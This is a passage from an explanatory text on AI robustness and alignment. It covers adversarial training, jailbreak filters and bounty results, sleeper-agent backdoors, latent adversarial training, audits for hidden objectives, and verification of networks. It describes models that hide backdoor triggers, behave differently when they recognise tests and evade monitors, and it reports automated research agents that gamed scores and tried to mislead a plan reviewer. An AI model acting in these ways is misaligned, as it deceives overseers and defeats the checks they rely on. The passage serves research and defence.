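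Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reduce the success rate to a given level, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

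The protection also depended on where the string appeared. The models had trained on strings at the end of the text. When the attack put the string slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones lost more of it. When the attack put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once per model because it was expensive, but the result resembles KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring.

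They also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let D be the computing power a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the amount an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts. For a model of fixed size, their measurements roughly follow

A = cDˢ

where c and s are constants. If s is 1, doubling D also doubles A. In the main spam experiment, s was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so the attacker's costs rose more slowly than the defender's. For example, if s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

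The larger the model, the more compute an attacker needed to overcome the same amount of defensive compute. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This gives some reason for optimism, but it extrapolates from modest models and simple tasks to systems that nobody had tested in this way. Even a defence that keeps an attack's success rate down to 2% of texts leaves a model far from worst-case robust.

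### Filters on a deployed chatbot

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used adversarial training on a larger scale to build filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models, rather than people, write the training examples from a list of rules, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The list describes both forbidden content and permitted content that a filter might mistake for it, such as explanations of school chemistry.

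The training data take shape in three steps:

1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automatic tools vary these texts by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.

Sharma and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the results and on a large collection of harmless texts. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. At each word or word fragment, the second classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the chatbot if the risk is too high. Larger classifiers and more training data both improved robustness, in line with Redwood's suspicion.

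To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively tried, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No one found a single method that got at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers on all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary requests people send to Claude. Strictness did little harm in Redwood's story filter, but it is a bigger problem for an assistant, because a student who asks a chemistry question needs an answer to that question.

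Many of the best attempts exploited the grading rather than getting past the filter. An automatic grader awarded points for relevant details, and some participants scored well by obtaining very long answers. Another apparent success came from a programming error that let the chatbot keep writing briefly after the classifier had signaled it to stop, which shows that a good classifier is not enough if the software around it fails.

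Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of the filter, aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The tests included techniques that Anthropic had left out of the training data. The filter raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

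Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters in February 2025. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout.

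Participants in the earlier test had obtained some harmful answers even without a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues argued that a novice would need many correct answers to make a weapon. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a ten-step process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Judging a safeguard by whether it blocks the whole process is sensible for some kinds of misuse, but not for an agent that can delete a hospital's records in a single action.

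Attackers also found new ways around the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a harmful request through harmless text and others that made the chatbot disguise its answer. A disguised answer may look innocent to a classifier that has not seen the request, so Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads the request and the answer together. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges.

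The final system replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that Claude already produces as it writes. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier examines it, and the system combines their scores. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining scores works better when the sources make different mistakes, so the probe complements a separate classifier better than a second one would.

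Cunningham and colleagues counted a failure as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's answer:

| Filter | Cost relative to the older filters | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
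| With a cheap classifier in front | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The cost clearly fell, and Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. In a month of trials on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of requests to be refused. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system had been no better than the older filters, 198,000 independent attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also differed in their questions and rewards.

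No participant had found a universal jailbreak for the final system by January 2026. Participants in the reward programme had not found one for the intermediate system with the low-compute classifier either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A more skilled or better-equipped group of attackers can therefore find weaknesses that another group missed.

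### Behaviour that hides from tests

Jailbreaks require an attacker, but a deceptively aligned model would look on its own for the right moment to misbehave. Adversarial training might make it choose that moment more carefully. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues studied part of this danger by training language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then do something harmful.

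*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the models' triggered misbehaviour could survive the researchers' attempts to remove it with training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

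Suppose a model writes harmful code whenever a prompt contains the date 2031, and an adversary discovers that 2013 sometimes has the same effect. Training then penalizes the model for writing harmful code when it sees 2013. The model could avoid the penalty by never writing harmful code, or by learning to tell 2013 from 2031. If the adversary never tries 2031, nothing in the training data favours the harmless solution.

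Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so their experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a model that hides its aims. It does show that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once a model has it, and that the model can pass tests afterwards and still have it.

Some later evidence does not depend on planted behaviour. The survey cites tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. After scheming against its overseers, the model sometimes kept up the deception when the testers asked follow-up questions. This shows that deception can persist within a conversation, which is a much weaker result than persistence through further training.

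A model that could distinguish tests from real use would not need a special trigger to behave differently in each. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognized it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such recognition weakens the evidence from good behaviour in a test, because the model might have behaved differently if it had thought the situation was real. It does not show that the model is deceptive, since an honest model may also notice that a situation is artificial.

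This is a particular problem for adversarial training, because the implausible situations that Christiano wanted the adversary to invent are also the easiest to recognize as tests. Training might then reinforce good behaviour only where a deceptively aligned model already expected to be watched. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning would not fully measure the problem, because a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

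### AI systems that repair other AI systems

If finding attacks and testing repairs is slow and expensive, AI systems might take over some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief).

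For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and train the target model for about half an hour on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five sets of test questions, called benchmarks, and rejected the model if its general abilities had clearly declined.

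On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that achieves 40% on all three benchmarks gets a score of 40%, while one that achieves 90% on two and 0% on the third gets a score of zero, even though its ordinary average is 60%. This scoring discouraged the agents from fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others.

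Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks improved the model on the hidden one too. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate tests, an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns, and the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, their repairs did not carry over to unseen cases, just as KataGo's practice against one version of a problem prepared it poorly for others.

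The repairs were often far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement, which was still useful progress by the field's standards. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

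In a harder case, Chen and colleagues had a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together, because correcting one can make another worse. They rejected repairs that made Opus 4.8 more likely to recognize tests, since these might improve its behaviour only when it is observed. After about 60 hours, the best repair scored 65% in the AI auditor's tests, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its repair, so the comparison may make the repair look better than it is.

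Monitors found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warned that an agent more determined to raise its score might cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

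Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their approach works only on failures that someone has already identified and can measure. An agent cannot improve a score for a rare failure that no benchmark tests, and a model could do better on every hidden benchmark while keeping a one-in-a-billion fault. Their conclusion that AI can help repair well-understood failures is therefore compatible with the more pessimistic *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that automated research could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a model that they had failed to align. An overseer that is good at judging single actions would not necessarily catch these mistakes, because judging whether a whole programme of research supports its conclusion is much harder.

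## Searching inside the model

An adversary may know that a model would fail in a certain situation and still be unable to create that situation. Redwood Research gives an example, which it admits is contrived, of a model that fails when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. The blockchain is the public record of Bitcoin transactions, and a worldwide network of computers adds a block to it about every ten minutes. Each block takes an enormous amount of computation to produce but very little to check. A model could therefore easily recognize a blockchain from 2030, but an adversary who wanted to show it one today would have to do years of the network's work in advance.

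Christiano had earlier used the number RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. Anyone who proposed the right primes could prove it by multiplying them. Factoring 8,633 by hand, for example, takes a while, but checking that it equals 89 × 97 takes only a moment. A deceptively aligned model could behave well until the factors of RSA-2048 appeared in its input. Their appearance would be almost conclusive evidence that the model was not in training, because its developers cannot factor the number, but someone may well publish the factors while the model is in use.

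Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a model could make its misbehavior depend on any condition that is easier to check than to produce. It could even misbehave only when shown a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. In that case the adversary could not show that any input would trigger the misbehavior.

### Describing a failure instead of constructing it

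Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it supply a pseudo-input, such as the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of an actual input. The overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalizes the model if that behavior would be bad.

Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of possible inputs, to meet two requirements. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model fails, if any exist. These requirements conflict because a wider range of descriptions helps the adversary but can make the model's task impossible. He would therefore exclude a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the failure is part of the description.

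The model's task also depends on what counts as acceptable. Christiano wanted a standard that would not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. A file agent that refuses to touch any file is useless but acceptable, and the ordinary reward for good work encourages it to do more.

Hubinger turned the proposal into a formula. Let M be the model and x an input it meets in deployment. Let C(M, x) mean that M behaves unacceptably on x, and let α(x) mean that x fits the description α. Then

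P(C(M, x)) ≈ max_α P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x))

The adversary looks for the description that maximizes the product on the right. The overseer estimates both probabilities, and their product is the training penalty.

Suppose the overseer expects one deployment input in 10,000 to contain a blockchain from 2030, and thinks the model has a 50% chance of behaving unacceptably on such an input. The penalty is 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005. The description "the user is angry" might fit one input in ten, but if the model misbehaves on only one in ten million of those, the penalty is 0.00000001. The adversary does 5,000 times better with the blockchain. If training then reduces the chance of unacceptable behavior on blockchain inputs from 50% to 0.1%, their penalty falls to 0.0000001.

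Multiplying by the probability of the situation also makes Christiano's restriction on descriptions less important, because an input that would turn any model murderous adds little to the penalty if it is extremely unlikely to arise.

The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to a failure, so it cannot exceed the total probability of failure. As a commenter on the post noted, the two are equal only if the best description covers every failure. Suppose the total is 0.0001, split equally between inputs with blockchains and inputs with the factors of RSA-2048, and no input contains both. Each description then gives only 0.00005. The adversary could describe both at once, or offer "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". The latter covers every failure, but the overseer must still work out how likely such an input is. ARC's estimates of very small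 probabilities also do not require a failing input, and Christiano saw formal proofs as another way to widen the set of attacks.

### What the overseer has to infer

The overseer must predict what a model would do on an input that nobody can show the model. Hubinger gave two reasons why this might be possible. First, the model's behaviour should depend only on conditions it can check, so the overseer can ignore all others. Second, an overseer made of many copies of the model working together should know about every condition that a single copy knows about. For RSA-2048, the overseer would need to find the part of the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, and then see what a match triggers, but it would not need to know the factors.

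The penalty gives a guarantee only if the overseer is right whenever it concludes that failure is very unlikely. This requires that no bad model can mislead the overseer into that conclusion, and that the adversary can find a description that reveals the danger. Distrusting every model by default helps considerably, because the overseer then rejects bad models it cannot understand. But it also rejects good models it cannot understand, so training must be able to find a model that is good, competitive and transparent enough to convince the overseer. Hubinger thought this condition was the most critical, and that the whole approach had little chance of working without much better tools for understanding models.

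Some models would be hard to judge even with good tools. A model might have no plan to deceive anyone now but form one if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The overseer would have to predict the model's future reasoning as well as identify its current aims. Another model might predict what the overseer will notice and misbehave only when it expects to go undetected.

Another risk is that an overseer built from copies of a malign model will itself be malign. Hubinger suggested using an older version that people already trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training updates to become able to deceive that version. The developers could stop before then and have the trusted version check the model halfway through the updates, then halfway through whichever half introduced the bad behaviour, and so on. About ten checks would find the responsible update, and the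 developers could resume training from just before it. This works only if the behaviour persists once it appears and the trusted version detects it at every check.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Nobody can yet make these inferences reliably for a large language model. Researchers have instead developed latent adversarial training, in which the adversary directly changes the model's activations rather than describing a situation. The activations, or latent state, are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input.

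Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into two parts. The first, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into an output. Training then aims for

min_θ Σᵢ max_(‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε) L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The adversary raises the penalty L and training adjusts the weights θ to lower it, as in the min-max formula for photographs. The only difference is that the adversary adds its change δᵢ, which can be no larger than ε, to the activations instead of the pixels.

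An adversary that changes a model's activations directly can create states that no input can produce. Suppose a layer turns a single number x into the pair (x, x²). Real inputs can produce (1, 1) or (2, 4) but never (2, 5). An adversary that adds (0, 1) to the activations for x = 2 creates that state, and the rest of the network processes it as usual. Real networks have the same property. Casper and colleagues note that the mapping from one layer to the next usually does not reach every possible state.

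In principle, an adversary could therefore put a model into the state that verifying a blockchain from 2030 would produce. Nobody would need to build the blockchain or even know that the model checks for one. Such a state is a pseudo-input, but unlike Hubinger's descriptions, it comes with no estimate of how likely the corresponding situation is, and people usually cannot tell what situation, if any, it represents.

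If the limit ε on the size of the perturbation is too small, the adversary may never reach the dangerous state, but if it is too large, the model is trained mostly on states unrelated to anything it will encounter. Casper and colleagues reduced the second problem by keeping each activation within the range they saw on ordinary inputs, but they found it hard to choose ε in a principled way or to say what a given size means.

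### The first results

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, also called trojans, in several networks. They then trained the networks on clean, trigger-free data with three kinds of disturbance: attacks on the input or its first numerical encoding, attacks on deeper activations, and random changes to those activations.

On a task of recognizing objects in photographs, attacks on deeper activations clearly worked best. They improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness to new attacks 68% more than attacks on the pixels did, and were just as far ahead at removing trojans triggered by a small image patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of a photograph, and about 1% on Redwood's injury data, where the networks faced adversarial examples that Redwood's contractors had written.

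In a chatbot with seven billion parameters, latent attacks removed trojans better than attacks on the encoded words with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched, much as adversarial training had done to some of the sleeper agents. Training can therefore make a network more robust to the adversary's changes while further entrenching a behaviour that those changes never trigger.

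Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which tries only to make the correct output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a particular bad output to aim for. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses this targeted method for comparison, writes the objective as

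min_θ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where y is a harmless answer, such as a refusal, and ỹ is a harmful one. In that paper's version, δ must have a length below 6, and the adversary gets 16 steps to improve it.

The penalty for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.001. The objective, which is the penalty for refusing minus the penalty for the harmful answer, is then 0.11 − 6.91, or −6.8. If the adversary finds a change that lowers the probability of refusal to 0.1 and raises that of the harmful answer to 0.6, the objective rises to 2.30 − 0.51, or about 1.8. Training adjusts the weights to lower the objective while the change is still in place, so the model learns to refuse even in the altered state.

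Sheshadri and colleagues applied this, together with similar attacks on the encoded words, to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. One common jailbreak starts the model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer. It worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary training to refuse, and 6.8% after the combined adversarial training. For nonsense strings that a program had optimized, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about 2.5 percentage points. On an older Llama model, the method matched or beat a leading form of adversarial training on nearly every measure, with about one seven-hundredth of the computation. But Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, for instance by posing as a history student.

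They also tried to remove backdoors that other researchers had planted in five models. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret keyword. The team didn't use the keywords but knew roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one keyword, the score was −12.9 before treatment, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred answers, and +2.7 when the team added latent attacks. Adding latent attacks greatly improved the scores of all five models, while ordinary training alone did little for most of them and made one backdoor stronger.

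Sheshadri and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they suggested that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. They specified which kind of harm the adversary should target, but a deceptively aligned model might do something that nobody had thought to put in the training data. The models also had fewer than ten billion parameters, and their backdoors responded to simple keywords rather than to a judgement that the overseer was absent.

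Another of their experiments suggests that the training suppressed bad behaviour more than it removed the underlying ability. They made models forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, then trained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this restored about 75% of the lost performance in models without latent adversarial training and about 60% in models with it.

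### Newer forms of latent adversarial training

A targeted adversary tends to keep finding the same kind of failure. Two methods from 2025 don't use a target answer. Both rely on the finding that a model's activations on harmful requests differ from those on harmless ones in a fairly consistent direction. ReFAT moves the activations along that direction, so that the rest of the network processes a harmful request as if it were harmless, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Deep-Refusal does something similar at randomly chosen layers and words.

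*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods mostly make a model comply directly, whereas real jailbreaks also work through role-play, other languages or computer code. The paper's adversary searches for many changes at once. It adds each change to an early layer and measures the resulting shift in a deeper layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It then tries to maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts.

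This measure rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of √18, or about 4.2, if they point in the same direction, and 6 if they are at right angles. The adversary therefore gains more from finding a new way to change the model's behaviour than from finding a second version of an old one. Some of the changes it learned made models answer in other languages, and others produced role-play or code.

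The table gives some results for Qwen2.5, a chatbot with seven billion parameters. The attack scores measure how harmful its answers were on average, so lower is better.

| Training | Optimized strings | Requests disguised as code | Harmless but sensitive questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted latent attacks (2024) | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| ReFAT (2025) | 6.2 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
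| Deep-Refusal (2025) | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.1% |
| Many different latent attacks (2026) | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

The older methods did well against optimized strings but hardly helped against requests disguised as code. Variety in the changes made the difference. In a further test, Chen and colleagues trained the model on only the 64 most dissimilar of 512 changes, and it did as well as with all 512.

Against a program that repeatedly rewrites its request until the model complies, the new method reduced Qwen's score only from 34.3 to 11.6. It also made the model refuse more than twice as many harmless questions. On a Llama 3 model, such refusals rose from 10% to 20%, although the targeted method had raised them to 38%. All the attacks were of known kinds, and an average score is weak evidence about the worst input. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that every method of this type adds a change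 to the activations and so explores only states near those the model already enters. A state that represents a verified blockchain could be far from any of those.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to generalize by leaving harmful requests out of training. The adversary looks for internal changes that would make a model respond wrongly to 66 statements about personality traits, and training teaches the model to keep the intended traits despite those changes. Standard latent adversarial training uses about 150,000 harmless examples and thousands of harmful ones. The paper argues that because training never mentions any harm, every harm tests whether the traits carry over. The approach would be attractive for unforeseen failures, but it relies on the good traits persisting in the rare situations where a deceptive model would stop pretending.

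### Why malign machinery might be visible

Latent attacks search a model's internal states but don't require anyone to understand them. Christiano hoped that overseers could also look inside a model and see what it was thinking. In 2018 he illustrated this with a story about aliens who simulate human evolution to breed a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and train them to solve alien problems. After a few generations of selection, every remaining human solves whatever problem the aliens set. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always will. If they could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

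He thought that malign failures should be easier to find in this way than benign ones. To fail malignly, a model has to use its intelligence for a bad end. When developers train a model by gradually adjusting its weights, a part of it becomes intelligent only because it helps the model do well in training, so a part that never does anything in training stays incompetent. The machinery behind a malign failure must therefore already run on training data, though under conditions where it does no harm.

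For example, to deceive its monitor one day, a file agent would need to predict what the monitor will notice and plan several steps ahead. It would have to develop these abilities on ordinary jobs, such as scheduling backups and explaining its work to users. An overseer who studied the agent on those jobs might see that it always consults its model of the monitor before acting, even when it then does nothing wrong. The overseer would not need to guess which input would trigger the deception.

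Shah thought transparency could make a system safer but doubted that it could give a guarantee, because nobody could be sure that the tools showed, in a form people understand, every way a model might fail. He also thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems would not generalize well beyond their training data, and he was not confident of that. Christiano replied that he had not meant to assume this. He argued that a model may behave very intelligently in new situations, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something in training, since they could not have become intelligent otherwise. Shah accepted this and said he had misread the passage.

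The argument narrows the search because the ability to plan must show up in training, but the test that redirects this ability is still hard to find because it need not be intelligent. For example, checking whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048 takes very little machinery. A general ability to judge whether a situation is real may also be useful for ordinary work, so finding it in a model would not prove that the model is deceptive. In the debate over Christiano's proposals, one commenter described a more pessimistic view, in which a model might devote only 1% of its thinking to whether it should turn on its overseers and could hide that thinking in so many ways that only a complete understanding of the model would reveal it.

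Understanding a model's thoughts deeply probably also requires an overseer much smarter than the model, which Christiano hoped to get from amplification. Hubinger hoped to make the overseer's work easier by building models with separate parts for world knowledge, planning method and objective. The overseer could then concentrate on the objective and check only that the other parts were neutral. A reader doubted that future models would divide so neatly, since many ways of thinking intelligently may not separate into these parts.

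Partial insight could still be useful. Hubinger suggested finding out how a model distinguishes training from deployment, and using it only on inputs that it cannot distinguish from training. A deceptive model could then do no better than misbehave at random. Suppose the overseer catches every lapse in n training inputs, and the model misbehaves at the rate that maximizes its chance of passing them all and then misbehaving at least once in m deployment inputs. If it passes training, its chance of misbehaving in deployment is m/(m + n). After a million training inputs, that is about 1% over 10,000 uses, but 50% over a million uses. The method is therefore better suited to a model that does a few important jobs than to a chatbot that answers billions of questions.

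### Looking for a planted aim

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim that others have trained into a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment with a language model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The researchers first taught the model about a list of supposed flaws in these graders, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general aim rather than a set of habits.

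Four teams that knew nothing about this training then investigated the model, and three discovered the hidden objective. Their methods included conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour, searches through the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. The three successes are encouraging, but they don't show how much studying the model's internals helped, because those teams also had the training data. With real deceptive alignment, the data might not show so clearly where the aim came from.

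Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. In 2026 a larger test called AuditBench used 56 models that had hidden behaviours of 14 kinds and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts and examined the model's answers. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped but were less effective overall, and some that worked well on their own did not help the investigator.

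These experiments give only limited support to Christiano's hope. The auditors knew there was probably something to find, and the hidden behaviours had to appear often enough for the researchers to confirm that they had planted them. Prompting would reveal much less about a model that misbehaved only when it saw a blockchain from 2030. Tools that read internal activity would matter most in that case, but so far they have been weaker than prompting.

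### Training against what the tools reveal

Once a tool has revealed a malign aim, developers could discard the model and start again, or they could keep training it until the tool no longer finds anything. Further training is cheaper but may ruin the tool, because it carries the danger that Christiano saw in repeated training on visible failures, which is that failures people cannot understand may remain.

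Suppose 100 training runs produce 90 good models, nine deceptive ones that the tool can detect and one that it cannot. If the developers discard the nine, one of the remaining 91 models is deceptive, or about 1.1%. Suppose they instead train the nine until the tool finds nothing wrong, and that this corrects six but teaches three to hide their aims. All 100 models then pass, but four are deceptive. A model that passes is nearly four times as likely to be deceptive as when the nine were discarded, even though the result looks better because every run produced a usable model.

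Relaxed adversarial training is exposed to this danger because the overseer's findings are part of the penalty. A commenter on Hubinger's post worried that it might amount to training a model to be deceptive. Hubinger replied that the overseer has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage the model isn't trying to trick anyone, so the remaining risk is overfitting, where training finds a model that happens to pass the overseer's test without having the property the test is supposed to measure. He thought this problem was solvable.

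*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares training a model against the overseer's findings to only checking it occasionally. Occasional checks keep the findings out of training, but a model may become deceptive between checks and start to hide its thoughts before the next one. Constant training pressure might prevent deception, but it could also produce a model with obscure internals that passes every check. The choice depends on whether this pressure makes models more or less transparent.

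Hubinger hoped to avoid the problem by testing for a simpler property that rules out deception. His main candidate was myopia, in which a model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the overseer would have said, without considering later consequences. A myopic model has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity. Verifying myopia might be easier for an overseer than searching for every possible deceptive plan. But the test would still have to identify myopia correctly from the model's internals, while training pushed the model towards whatever passes the test.

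Experiments have since shown that models trained against monitors of their activations or written reasoning can learn to evade the monitors and keep the unwanted behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for a final check. This works only while models rarely fail the check, because reworking a model until it passes also selects for models that evade the tool, though much more slowly than training against it would.

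## Proving that no failing input exists

A search that finds no failing inputs does not prove that none exist. To rule them out, developers need a certificate, which is a checkable proof that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. For a photo classifier, the property might be that the label of a certain photograph stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) used a change this small to make a classifier label a sloth as a race car with more than 99% confidence.

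Verification programs analyse all the altered versions of a photograph together, because there are too many to check one by one. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can take five values, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions.

### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest way to prove that no failing input exists is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input number with a range and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit of the network could take.

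Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units and its output are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

where ReLU(z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The program reasons as follows:

1. Each difference lies between −1 and 1.
2. Each hidden unit therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2.

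The true maximum is 1, because the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The program overestimates it by treating the hidden units as independent. In fact, h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ is then 0.

The bound of 2 is still valid. It proves that the output never exceeds 2.5, but not that the output never exceeds 1.5, which is also true. Kohli and colleagues describe their own, more refined bounding method as sound but incomplete, and this method is too. It never proves anything false, but it may fail to prove something true. A search, by contrast, can underestimate the maximum output. It might try x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and find an output of 1, but that doesn't show whether some other input gives more.

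Better verifiers keep track of how the hidden units depend on the inputs. One method, linear bound propagation, bounds each hidden unit by a linear function of the inputs. Let z be x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. Similarly, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two inequalities shows that the output is at most 1, which is its true maximum.

A verifier can also split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. But each unit that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Exact answers are computationally hard in general, and practical verifiers split only where their bounds are too loose. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bounding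 methods can overestimate severely but work well in practice.

### Training a network to be verifiable

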